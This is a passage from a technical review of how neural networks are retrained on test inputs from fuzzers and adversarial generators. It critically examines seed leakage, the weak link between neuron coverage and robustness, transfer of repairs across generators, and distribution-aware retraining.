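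Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, studied networks that choose a steering angle from a dashboard image. They altered images with blur, rotation, rain, fog and other effects, and counted an error when the network's angle differed too much from the human driver's. A large rotation may change the correct angle, so they kept a simple alteration only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter also discards valid alterations that the network handles badly on average. They exempted rain and fog because weather should not change where the road goes. They looked through the 6,339 errors they had counted and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective.

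They then retrained one model, called Epoch, on its original training data plus a random 66% of a set of images with added rain or fog. They tested it on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between the two angles) fell from 0.18 to 0.10 with fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 with rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered images. The 46% improvement that the paper highlights is the drop in error for rain.

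This was closer to ordinary data augmentation than to repair, because Tian and colleagues chose the added images at random, whether or not the model failed on them. They also split the added and test images at random from the same file of driving images, so the same frame could appear with rain in the retraining set and with fog in the test set. They did not compare the result with a model that received extra unaltered images from that file, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weather effects and how much from seeing more of the same road. In a later experiment, described below, images made by DeepTest harmed a different model.

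### Generating images in order to retrain

Later researchers generated inputs specifically for retraining. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes SENSEI, a tool that works during training. It looks for the most useful variant of a training image to train on, using a genetic search that repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. To save time, it skips the search for many images. This design avoids seed leakage because the seeds are training images, but it leaves no separate collection of failures for a person or a validator to inspect before training. The natural baseline is ordinary random augmentation, which also trains the network on altered images with inherited labels. Comparing SENSEI with no augmentation would not separate the benefit of the search from gains that random changes might also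 have produced.

*CAGFuzz* (2019) tried to keep each generated image's meaning intact by using cosine similarity to compare the features a neural network extracts from the image with those of its seed. It reports that retraining on the resulting images improved accuracy in experiments on three standard datasets. A check like this is aimed at label-changed inputs, but it works only if the features distinguish the classes in question. If they barely separate a 4 from a 9, the check would let through a 9 that had become a 4.

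The most detailed retraining experiment of this period dates from 2021. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, objected that earlier papers, including those on DeepXplore and DeepTest, had measured accuracy while claiming robustness. They defined robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples that a named attack makes from a validation set, and designed a score to predict which generated images would improve it. Let x be the seed, x̃ the generated image, ε the largest allowed change to any pixel, and g the gradient of the loss at x̃. The score is:

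c(x̃) = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| − Σᵢ (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) · gᵢ

The first sum estimates how much the loss could rise along this gradient if every pixel moved from its seed value to the limit. The second estimates how much of that rise the generated image already produces. A score of zero means that, to a first approximation, no allowed change would raise the loss further, so the image is about as hard as any image near its seed can be. For retraining, the researchers selected either equal numbers of images from the two ends of the score's range or images spread evenly across it. They mixed easy and hard examples, following earlier work on adversarial training.

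They ran the experiment on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They generated images with the FGSM and PGD attacks and with the coverage-guided tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. They selected 1% to 10% of each collection, added these images to the training data, and trained for 10 more passes, or 40 for CIFAR-10. The baseline was DeepGini, which selects the images the network is least certain about. The test data were 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD examples for each dataset.

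Wang and colleagues report a 67.02% increase in robustness, a gain 50.65% larger than DeepGini's, which was therefore about 44%. Both methods chose the same number of images from the same pool, so this is a fair test of selection. It is a weaker test of retraining, because the same attacks, with the same settings, produced the test data and some of the retraining data.

Retraining on images from the coverage-guided tools also raised robustness to the attacks, by 53.39% on average with ADAPT, 48.36% with DeepXplore and 31.18% with DLFuzz. This is some evidence that robustness transfers, although all three tools and both attacks follow the network's gradients. The researchers also evaluated networks retrained on attack images against tests from the three tools. The last three columns of the table give these results, averaged over the selection methods. The clean accuracy figures are for networks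 retrained on 10% of the attack images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | On DeepXplore tests | On DLFuzz tests | On ADAPT tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.02 | 98.95 | 80.14 | 72.24 | 76.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.70 | 90.63 | 44.56 | 33.58 | 43.32 |
| SVHN | 88.84 | 87.13 | 34.55 | 31.00 | 24.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.39 | 90.13 | 19.44 | 13.93 | 17.64 |

On average, accuracy on the tools' tests was 18.64 to 26.41 points lower than on the attack examples. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks still failed more than four in five of these tests. Wang and colleagues don't report the original networks' accuracy on the same tests, so the table doesn't show how much retraining changed it. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points on three datasets and by 1.71 points on SVHN.

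They also built a generator around the score, FOL-Fuzz, and ran it for the same time as ADAPT. In 20 minutes, FOL-Fuzz produced fewer images per dataset than ADAPT, 13,667 on average compared with 17,864, but robustness rose by 51.1%, compared with 34.17% for ADAPT. FOL-Fuzz searches for images with certain levels of loss and PGD searches for images with high loss, so FOL-Fuzz probably had an advantage on a test set that was half PGD examples. The paper reports no human check of the generated images.

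### FuzzInsight

*FuzzInsight*, a study by Vekariya and colleagues named after their tool, is the largest and most recent of these experiments. They used LeNet-5 (a small early network) for MNIST, a larger network for SVHN and GTSRB (photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign), and VGG-16 (a deep network) for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They combined seven coverage criteria with three rules for choosing seeds and ran the fuzzer for 15,000 steps with each combination. The runs produced 1,539,109 failing images.

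Vekariya and colleagues retrained a network on the failures found under one criterion and tested it on failures found under the others. (They mention five test sets, although seven criteria would leave six.) They say they used only the failures for retraining, and they mention no original training images. Taken literally, this means they fine-tuned on failures alone, which theory suggests should be the riskiest procedure for clean accuracy.

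| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Seeds available | Failing images | Accuracy on held-out failures before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98 | 9,860 | 163,327 | 2.66 | 89.44 |
| SVHN | 92.83 | 24,166 | 261,509 | 7.12 | 68.63 |
| GTSRB | 99.69 | 12,593 | 190,984 | 1.13 | 77.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.00 | 7,400 | 923,289 | 0.39 | 85.44 |

Mean accuracy on held-out failures rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. The results for the different coverage criteria were close together.

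The paper reports clean accuracy inconsistently. Its introduction gives a mean drop of 0.37 points and a maximum of 2.35. The results section gives a drop of 2.01 to 3.1 points on GTSRB, depending on the criterion, and the conclusion reports that all changes are below 3 points. The 2.35 may be an average over criteria for one dataset, although the paper presents it as the maximum. The mean also combines losses with a gain of more than 3 points on CIFAR-100, so it is a poor guide to the change in any single network.

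A drop of 3.1 points from 99.69% accuracy raises the number of mistakes on GTSRB's 12,631 test images from about 40 to about 430. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that, because its accuracy was so high, the network was close to overfitting (fitting details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones). But high accuracy on images outside the training set is not normally a sign of overfitting, and a network fine-tuned without its original data may instead have lost some of what it had learned.

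### Seed leakage

FuzzInsight took its seeds from the test set that was also used to measure clean accuracy. Retraining therefore included altered copies of test images with their true labels. Vekariya and colleagues call the test set an independent benchmark because the original images were not used in retraining, but a network that has learned the label of a foggy photograph of a traffic sign has an advantage when it is tested on the same photograph without the fog.

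The overlap can be almost complete. With the researchers' proposed seed-selection rule, 99.4% of the CIFAR-100 seeds and 83.1% of the GTSRB seeds led to at least one failure. On GTSRB, all but 38 of the 12,631 test images were available as seeds, so the fuzzer could have altered nearly any clean test image and added the result to the retraining data.

Leakage can help explain why clean accuracy rose on CIFAR-100, even though the network already classified every seed correctly. Remembering the seeds could at most keep accuracy at 74%, so any rise had to come from the 2,600 test images that were never seeds. But retraining normally corrects some answers and makes others wrong, and leakage protects against the new errors without affecting the corrections.

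As an invented example, suppose that retraining lowers a network's accuracy on entirely new images from 74% to 65%. It still classifies 97% of the 7,400 seeds correctly because it trained on altered copies of them, which gives 7,178 correct images. It also gets 15% of the other 2,600 right through chance changes, which adds 390. Its measured accuracy is therefore 75.7%, a gain of 1.7 points, even though its accuracy on new images fell by 9 points. The true effect may be much smaller. The actual gain on CIFAR-100 could also come from useful extra data, since the failures add labelled information about 7,400 images that the network had not trained on. In that case, though, retraining on the unaltered seeds might have worked as well or better.

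Leakage also affects accuracy on held-out failures. The fuzzing runs for different criteria use the same seeds and alter them with the same operations, so one test image may appear blurred in the retraining set and darkened in the held-out set. The network can then benefit from having trained on another version of the same image. On CIFAR-100 the retrained network scored 85.44% on held-out failures and about 77% on ordinary test images. Leakage probably explains part of this gap. Another part arises because all the failures come from images that the original network could classify correctly.

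Splitting the data by seed avoids both problems. The researchers would set some images aside before fuzzing, generate the retraining failures from the rest, and use the images they set aside for the clean test and the held-out failures. Vekariya and colleagues could have taken the seeds from their validation sets, which had 3,870 to 12,000 images for each dataset. Leakage is a much smaller concern in the DeepXplore experiment. Its seeds also seem to have come from the MNIST test set, but 100 altered copies can directly affect at most 100 of the 10,000 test images.

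### Seed diversity and overfitting

The choice of seeds made far more difference than the choice of coverage criterion. Vekariya and colleagues compared three rules for choosing them. TensorFuzz's rule picks the next seed at random from six candidates, the five newest images in the queue and one that can be any image. New images enter the queue when they increase coverage, so the fuzzer tends to keep altering descendants of the same few seeds. DeepHunter's rule lowers the probability of choosing an image each time the fuzzer alters it, down to a fixed minimum. Vekariya and colleagues' own rule, Equalized Sampling, skips any image whose original seed has already had more than 100 alterations. Setting that limit anywhere from 50 to 250 changed the share of seeds used by only about one percentage point.

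After retraining on TensorFuzz's failures, clean accuracy fell by 21.05 points on average. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 42.77 points, from 74% to about 31%. Accuracy on held-out CIFAR-100 failures rose by only about 24 points, compared with 84.05 for Equalized Sampling and about 77 for DeepHunter's rule. On the other datasets, Equalized Sampling and DeepHunter's rule gave similar results, with DeepHunter's slightly ahead on SVHN.

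This result is consistent with overfitting. TensorFuzz used at most 10.3% of the CIFAR-100 seeds, or about 760 images, which is fewer than eight per class. The fuzzer can generate thousands of failing inputs from them, but a hundred altered copies of one photograph of a fox still show the same fox in the same pose. A network trained only on such copies can lower its loss by memorizing the photographs instead of learning to recognize objects despite blur and fog. If it had learned to handle the distortions, its accuracy on other images distorted in the same ways should have risen much more.

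However, a rule that uses more seeds both makes the retraining data more varied and puts altered copies of more test images into it. Fewer than 8% of the CIFAR-100 test images had an altered copy in the retraining set with TensorFuzz, compared with over 73% with Equalized Sampling. Some of the 42.77-point loss may therefore be the normal effect of fine-tuning without the original data, which leakage hides under the other two rules. Separating the two explanations would require comparing narrow and broad selection with seeds from outside the test set. Adding the original training images would also show whether narrow selection is harmful in the more usual procedure, where clean data limit how far the network can drift.

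Other studies support choosing seeds broadly, at least for finding failures. *DeepHunter* (2019) reports that selecting diverse seeds mattered more than selecting recent ones for coverage and the number of defects found. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) built Aster, which generates replacement seeds for existing fuzzers. They report that it more than doubled the average number of failing images and made the retrained networks up to 55% more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks. These are again tests on attack examples, and a fuzzer that produces more images also supplies more retraining data, so the gain in robustness can't be attributed to diversity alone.

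### How to read a gain on held-out failures

The starting accuracy is low because it is measured on the original network's own failures, where that network should score exactly 0%. (FuzzInsight's 2.82% suggests that some failures did not reproduce, perhaps because saving an image rounds its pixel values.) Almost any other network will do better. A second network of the same design, trained on the original data from different random starting parameters, would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would classify some of the first network's failures correctly without having seen any generated image. Part of the 77-point gain comes from this effect, but nobody knows how much because none of the experiments in this section includes such a network.

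The gain also depends on the labels. Vekariya and colleagues say the files published with their paper include a validity assessment, but the paper gives no result from it. They point to an SVHN digit 6 that the network read as 5 after a contrast change and that a person can still easily identify, but single examples like this don't show how many of the 1.5 million images are valid. The researchers did not limit the total change to an image, because such limits exclude realistic effects like fog. The fuzzer also alters some images repeatedly, so distortions can accumulate. The researchers left out CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes altered images hard for people to recognise, but CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and supplied 60% of the failures.

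If a paper doesn't report what share of its generated inputs are valid, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from fixing real faults and how much from learning false labels. Even when the labels are correct, a before-and-after experiment can show only that the network has adapted to that generator's inputs, not that the improvement will transfer to other inputs.

The *RobOT* experiments did test across tools and found partial transfer among methods that all follow gradients. *FuzzInsight* tested across coverage criteria, which is a much weaker check because the alterations stay the same. Its results barely changed from one criterion to another, which fits independent evidence, discussed in the next section, that coverage guidance adds nothing to retraining.

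## Independent replications and repairs tested across generators

Researchers who did not build the generators have since checked two claims from these before-and-after experiments. The first is that coverage guidance produces better retraining data, and the second is that a repair made with one tool also works on failures found by another.

### Whether higher coverage means a better repair

Coverage-guided generators are based on an assumption from ordinary software testing, that tests which exercise more of the code tend to reveal more bugs, and fixing those bugs improves the program. For a neural network, the equivalent assumption is that retraining on inputs that raise coverage makes it more robust than retraining on inputs that do not.

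Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, from the tiny LeNet-1 to ResNet-101. They attacked each one with the gradient-based methods FGSM, JSMA (which changes the few most influential pixels) and C&W (which looks for a very small change that causes a confident error). For each attack, they added the successful images to the original training data and retrained the network, producing another 75 networks. They measured robustness in two ways that do not depend on any particular attack. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

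They then compared the rise in coverage, after adding the attack images to the test set, with the rise in robustness after retraining. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, takes every pair of retrained networks and checks whether the one with the larger rise in coverage also has the larger rise in robustness:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1 and is near 0 when the two quantities are unrelated. The 42 retrained MNIST networks give 861 pairs of networks, and the 33 for CIFAR-10 give 528. None of the eight coverage criteria had a positive correlation with any robustness measure. The only significant result was negative: on CIFAR-10, a larger rise in top-k neuron coverage (the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one input) went with a smaller gain in the CLEVER score. This may be chance, because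 eight criteria, four robustness measures and two datasets make 64 correlations, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none were real.

Dong and colleagues did not select inputs for coverage, so coverage changed only as a by-product of the attacks. They also pooled very different architectures. The GoogLeNet family often had correlations opposite to those of LeNet and VGG, and opposite correlations can cancel when pooled. Their results also do not show how often retraining lowers clean accuracy, because they accepted a retrained network only if it scored above 98% on MNIST or 85% on CIFAR-10.

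Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, selected inputs for coverage to retrain eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They picked the 250 images that raised coverage most from a large pool of generated failures, added them to the training data, and repeated this ten times, retraining a network on each enlarged set. Coverage kept growing, but none of their 11 robustness measures, such as the share of attacks that succeed, improved steadily with it. The correlations between coverage and robustness all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. The added images were only 4% of the final MNIST training set, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that needs more data.

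Other results from Yan and colleagues suggest why coverage is a poor guide. For some settings of neuron coverage, the original training data already scored 100%, so new images could not raise the score. Another criterion, which counts distinct patterns of highly active neurons, rose almost as much when they added unaltered images as when they added adversarial ones, so it measures little more than the number of images. They also modified a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time.

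*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates this work on 13 combinations of four datasets and nine models, including a larger network and higher-resolution images than the original study used. The replicators generated inputs that made the current network fail, retrained it, and then repeated both steps with the retrained network, which is closer to what a developer would do. Repairs made with inputs that raised coverage did not differ significantly from repairs made with inputs that left it unchanged (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487).

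A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that the two kinds of input are equally good. With 13 combinations, a sign test would reach significance only if one kind did better in at least 11 of them, so a modest advantage could go undetected. But using coverage takes computing time, and an advantage too small to detect here is unlikely to justify it. Vekariya and colleagues also saw similar gains whichever criterion guided their fuzzer.

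Most findings in favour of coverage concern uses other than repair. Yan et al. (2020), a separate study from the one above, reports some support for coverage as a measure of test effectiveness, and finds that criteria based on individual neurons complement those based on distance from the training data. The experiments in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* are closer to repair. Choosing retraining images by signals from inside the network, including neuron boundary coverage, raised accuracy more than choosing them by the network's outputs alone, but in some cases random selection beat every other method.

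### Repairing one generator's failures with another's

Testing a retrained network on images from a second generator helps show whether it has improved at its task or only adapted to the first tool. The network and task stay the same and the labels still come from the seeds, so only the source of the distortion changes. Among experiments with generated images, this is the most direct test of overfitting to a generator. Retraining on each tool's images and testing on the other's guards against one tool's images simply being easier.

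Yan and colleagues ran it with DeepHunter and PGD. DeepHunter changes pixel values by altering contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and moves pixels by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image. PGD only changes pixel values, within a small limit. The researchers retrained eight networks on coverage-guided images. They name DeepXplore and another tool as the source of these images in their plan but refer to DeepHunter in their results. They also trained the same eight designs with PGD adversarial training, which makes new PGD examples throughout training. The table gives changes from the original networks in percentage points, as a range where an entry covers several networks.

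| Networks | Trained on | Clean accuracy | DeepHunter images | Final accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three LeNets | DeepHunter | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.1 to +2.4 | 0 |
| MNIST, three LeNets | PGD | −2.0 to −1.1 | +0.2 to +3.4 | 10 to 31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | DeepHunter | −16.4 | +1.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | PGD | −5.0 | −1.7 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | DeepHunter | −82.8 | −47.4 | 10 |
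| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD | −5.0 | −1.4 | 41 |
| SVHN, three networks | DeepHunter | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to 1 |
| SVHN, three networks | PGD | −6.1 to −3.9 | −5.2 to −4.8 | 45 to 51 |

Training on DeepHunter images improved seven of the eight networks on such images, by 1 to 7 points. These gains are far smaller than the 77 points that FuzzInsight reports, partly because the original networks already classified many of the test images here correctly, with accuracies between 57% and 90%. The eighth network, VGG-16, fell to 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the size of DeepHunter's alterations, which made it hard for training to converge. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, since VGG-16 has many more parameters than ResNet-20.

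None of the networks retrained on DeepHunter images resisted PGD. PGD training improved accuracy on DeepHunter images for MNIST, although the paper's summary says it cannot improve accuracy on coverage-guided inputs. For LeNet-1 the gain was 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 from retraining on DeepHunter images. On SVHN, PGD training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on DeepHunter images and by 4 to 6 on clean images, so it seems to have made these networks worse at reading house numbers in general.

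Yan and colleagues attributed the lack of transfer to the two methods' different ways of altering an image. The replicators confirmed that networks trained on gradient-based failures did worse on DeepHunter's failures (p = 0.024). To test the explanation, they built two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one that only changes pixel values and one that only moves pixels. If geometry were the obstacle, gradient-based training should have repaired failures from the first version, whose changes are more like its own, but it did not. The replication paper gives no p-value for this comparison, and it reports the reverse result, that training on fuzzing failures does not repair gradient-based ones, only in its introduction. The replicators also found that clean accuracy was lower after retraining (p = 0.002). The loss was therefore consistent across models, but the p-value does not measure its size.

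These results show that the repairs were narrow. Whether they were also overfitted depends on what the network failed to learn. A network that misclassifies both blurred digits and digits with faint noise has two faults, and a repair isn't overfitted just because it fixes only one of them. Proving that a network had learned DeepHunter's blur instead of blur in general would require testing it on images blurred by a different program or on out-of-focus photographs.

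PGD, the second generator, may also be too strong an attack to show partial transfer. It brought almost every original network to about 0% accuracy, and the scores in the table appear to come from new attacks aimed at each retrained network, so a repair that made the network slightly harder to fool would still score 0%. Weaker attacks, or a measure of how large a change the attack needs, could reveal partial transfer. The *RobOT* experiments did find partial transfer, but among methods that all follow the network's gradients, while DeepHunter applies ready-made image operations. Transfer may therefore depend on how similarly two generators search.

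Even the pixel-only version of DeepHunter differs from PGD. DeepHunter can change contrast, which alters the whole image smoothly, whereas PGD adds fine-grained noise. DeepHunter also allows much larger changes to individual pixels. On MNIST, Yan and colleagues found that the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.96 to 0.99 of the full brightness range for the unrestricted DeepHunter, against 0.3 for PGD. This measure is a poor guide to validity, because shifting a white stroke sideways can produce an equally large change without changing the digit. Yan and colleagues nevertheless compare using such images to feeding a program inputs that may violate its preconditions.

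Invalid labels could hide a real repair. If some of DeepHunter's failures no longer show the seed's class, a network that learned from PGD examples to read digits better would be marked wrong for correct answers, while one retrained on DeepHunter's own output could score higher by learning the false labels. This would look the same as a failure to transfer. Yan and colleagues did not have people check the labels, so their results cannot separate this effect from the others. Repeating the test on failures whose labels people had confirmed would be a simple improvement.

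A more recent paper, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), introduces RLAB, a program that learns which distortions to apply to an image while seeing only the network's outputs. Its developers retrained networks on images from RLAB and from two existing attacks that also use only those outputs, SimBA and Square, then attacked each network with a method it had not trained on. Networks retrained on RLAB's images had lower error rates, at 7.81% under SimBA and 51.61% under Square. Under RLAB, the error rate was 88.6% for the network retrained on SimBA's images and 97.80% for the one retrained on Square's.

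This result could mean that RLAB's images covered most of the weaknesses that SimBA exploits and many others. It could also mean that SimBA is a weak attack that rarely fools any network, in which case the 7.81% would owe little to retraining. Telling these explanations apart requires each attack's error rate on the original network. The comparison carries less weight than the replication because RLAB's own developers ran it, but it suggests that retraining need not produce only narrow repairs and that some generators may produce better training inputs than others.

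### Person detection in crowded scenes

The experiments so far used small pictures, each with one label. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) worked on a more practical task, finding every person in photographs of crowds. They used YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and data from CrowdHuman, with 15,000 photographs for training and 4,370 for testing. They trained a baseline on 10,000 of the training photographs and kept the other 5,000 for finding failures. Because no seeds came from the test set, they avoided the seed leakage that complicates FuzzInsight's results.

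They altered images by changing brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, applying filters, and flipping, shifting, stretching and cropping. Before the final stretching and cropping, a check adapted from DeepHunter rejected images that had changed too much. The program then tried new alterations on each rejected image and dropped the image if it kept failing. When an alteration moved the people in a photograph, the program also moved the boxes marking them, so the labels stayed correct. In a second set of runs, they used Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report many false boxes.

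A detector outputs a set of boxes, so a failure has to be defined. Pavlitskaya and colleagues scored the network by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when it finds people and falls when it draws false boxes. They counted an altered image as a failure if its score was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% in a stricter version. In some runs they also required the altered image to raise neuron coverage or one of its variants. They retrained 20 networks, four without a coverage requirement and 16 with one.

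The paper reports average relative gains of 26.21% to 64.24%, depending on the type of robustness. Applied to the baseline's scores, they give these values:

| Test images | Baseline mAP | Retrained on ordinary alterations | Retrained on Daedalus images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| With synthetic corruptions | 25.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Attacked with Daedalus | 28.7 | 46.2 | 47.2 |

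Clean performance therefore rose by about 11 points. The paper lists the 26.21% as robustness to "naturally mutated data", but that figure matches the average change on the unaltered test images, and the test data included no separate set made with the ordinary alterations.

That gain on unaltered photographs is hard to attribute to the failures. For the ordinary alterations, Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both the original and the altered version of each failing photograph to the training data, so the retrained networks learned from real, labelled pictures of crowds that the baseline had never seen. The runs with flipped and darkened photographs and the runs with adversarial noise also ended with almost the same score on unaltered photographs, which suggests a shared cause, such as additional data or additional training. The natural control would have been to add a random part of the 5,000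 reserved photographs, unaltered.

Much of the apparent robustness has the same source. A detector that improves by 26% on clean photographs should do better on corrupted ones too. After retraining on ordinary alterations, the score on corrupted images rose by 37%, which leaves it about 9% higher than if it had risen only in proportion to the clean score. The network kept about 58% of its clean score on corrupted images before retraining and about 63% afterwards, a real but modest improvement.

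The gains on Daedalus images are larger, at 61% and 64%, and networks trained only on ordinary alterations did nearly as well as those trained on the attack. This may not show strong transfer, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues made the attack images in advance, one for each test photograph. As with FuzzInsight's held-out failures, almost any other network should do better on them than the one they were aimed at. Yan and colleagues seem to have used a harder test for their PGD scores, with new attacks on each retrained network, and there the transfer disappeared.

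Requiring coverage made no useful difference. Among networks retrained on ordinary alterations, the average gain on unaltered images was 26.29% with a coverage requirement and 25.93% without. The gain was 60.25% with and 63.46% without on Daedalus images, and 36.71% with and 39.34% without on corrupted images. Gains on Daedalus images ranged from 51% to 69% across networks that differed only in the coverage rule and the failure threshold, so the three-point difference between those averages means little.

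### Larger models and newer criteria

Most of the independent evidence on repair comes from networks that sort images of 28 or 32 pixels a side into ten classes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a larger network, on more realistic photographs and found the same result for coverage. They did not use new attacks to test how narrow the repair was, so only the coverage result clearly extends beyond small images.

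Neural coverage (NLC) is a leading candidate among newer coverage criteria that might do better than the ones in these studies. It measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together instead of checking neurons one at a time. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the total and the order of the tests can change it. They also question the original evidence for NLC, particularly how its inventors decided which test sets should score higher.

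*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria, including NLC, on language models from BERT to LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria respond to novelty and hardly at all to mistakes. Guiding a generator by the coverage of individual neurons increased the number of adversarial inputs it found by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The criteria were better at measuring diversity, and behaved as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 for another. These findings make it unlikely that coverage would pick out better retraining data for a language model, but the study did not retrain any model, so whether a repair would transfer remains open.

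Recent comparisons of generators do not settle this either. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares DeepHunter, Sinvad and two other tools on the failures they reveal, the naturalness and diversity of their images, and their efficiency, but it does not retrain networks on those images. Its results changed markedly with dataset complexity, so a tool's effect on MNIST may not hold for photographs.

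The available retraining result on ImageNet comes from a generator's own developers. *DILLEMA* (2025) combines language models with a diffusion model to generate images, and ResNet-18 was trained for 90 passes on these images and the original data. Accuracy rose by 52.27% on the generated images and by 20.19% on the original test suite. These percentages are probably relative, or the baseline was unusually weak, because a gain of 20.19 percentage points would lift a standard ResNet-18 from about 70% to about 90% on ImageNet, close to the best networks ever built. The experiment used no images from a second generator, so the 52.27% gain may be as narrow as the gains on DeepHunter's images.

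## Image experiments that compare valid with invalid added inputs

The experiments so far retrained networks on whatever failures a generator produced, so a change in accuracy could have come from the valid failures, the invalid ones or the extra training itself. A few researchers have tried to separate these effects, mostly by sorting failures with an automatic distribution check. Nobody has yet compared retraining on failures whose labels people had confirmed with retraining on the rest.

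### Sorting failures by distribution

*Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these studies, covering 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. It starts from the observation that a network can fail on a generated input either because the network has a fault or because the input is so unlike the training data that nobody should have expected a right answer. To separate the two cases, the researchers compared five out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unusual an input is for a trained network, and used the best one to sort inputs from eight kinds of alteration and six testing criteria. Some alterations and criteria tended to produce out-of-distribution inputs, and others tended to avoid them. The researchers then retrained networks on the sorted failures.

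Their main result is that retraining that took distribution into account beat retraining that did not by up to 21.5%. This is the largest gap, so the typical gap is smaller. The figure compares two ways of testing and retraining, not a retrained network with the original, so it does not show that out-of-distribution failures leave a network worse than before. It does give developers a reason to look at the distribution of the failures.

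Berend's short follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021), gives more detail about one version of the experiment. It used LeNet-5 for MNIST and DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, for CIFAR-10, with seeds from the training set. The detector was Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be equally unsure of every class on a collection of unrelated images, so that unfamiliar inputs later receive low confidence. Berend set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so 1% of the real training images would count as out-of-distribution. He then built the check into two coverage criteria and counted the failures that the fuzzer reported with and without it.

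| Dataset | Coverage criterion | Failures without the check | Failures with the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | K-multisection | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.76% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.77% |
| MNIST | K-multisection | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.72% |

The reduction only approximates the share of failures that were out-of-distribution, though Berend treats the two as equal. In one of the four settings, the number of correctly classified inputs rose slightly when he added the check, from 16,370 to 16,413. A filter can only remove inputs, so the check probably also changed which inputs the fuzzer went on to produce.

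He retrained networks on the original training set plus 10,000 failures, which he chose at random, only from the in-distribution failures, or only from the out-of-distribution failures. He tested each network on 2,000 other failures. The network retrained on in-distribution failures was 10.05% more accurate than the one retrained on random failures. With out-of-distribution failures alone, accuracy "decreases on average by 54.62%".

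This is the closest published design to a fair test, because the number of added images stays the same. The test images are failures, on which the original network should score about zero, so the 54.62% decrease must be relative to another retrained network, presumably the one that received random failures. All three networks may have improved on the test failures, with the one given out-of-distribution images improving least.

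The three groups differ in their share of out-of-distribution inputs. The in-distribution group has none, the last group has nothing else, and, if the table is a fair guide, a random sample of failures would be about half out-of-distribution on CIFAR-10 and about an eighth on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, then, removing the out-of-distribution half brought a modest gain, while removing the in-distribution half caused a large loss. If out-of-distribution inputs did harm in proportion to their number, the two changes should have been more alike. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which a few thousand useful failures bring most of the benefit and the out-of-distribution ones teach the network little about the test images. Berend reports no separate results for the two datasets, so this can't be checked.

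The results leave several other questions open:

- Berend did not report clean accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether out-of-distribution failures damage performance on ordinary images.
- He did not give the share of out-of-distribution inputs among the 2,000 test failures. If it was low, the test favoured the in-distribution group from the start.
- The test failures are altered copies of training images, and the unaltered originals stayed in the retraining data. The scores therefore describe how well a network handles new distortions of images it already knows.
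- The table implies fewer than 2,000 out-of-distribution failures for MNIST, far short of the 10,000 that the third group needed. The extra ones must have come from other runs, or the averages rest mainly on CIFAR-10.

More importantly, the detector ignores labels, as do the validators described earlier, so it would put ordinary-looking images with false labels in the in-distribution group. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about strange images but almost none about false labels.

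### Five generators and one network

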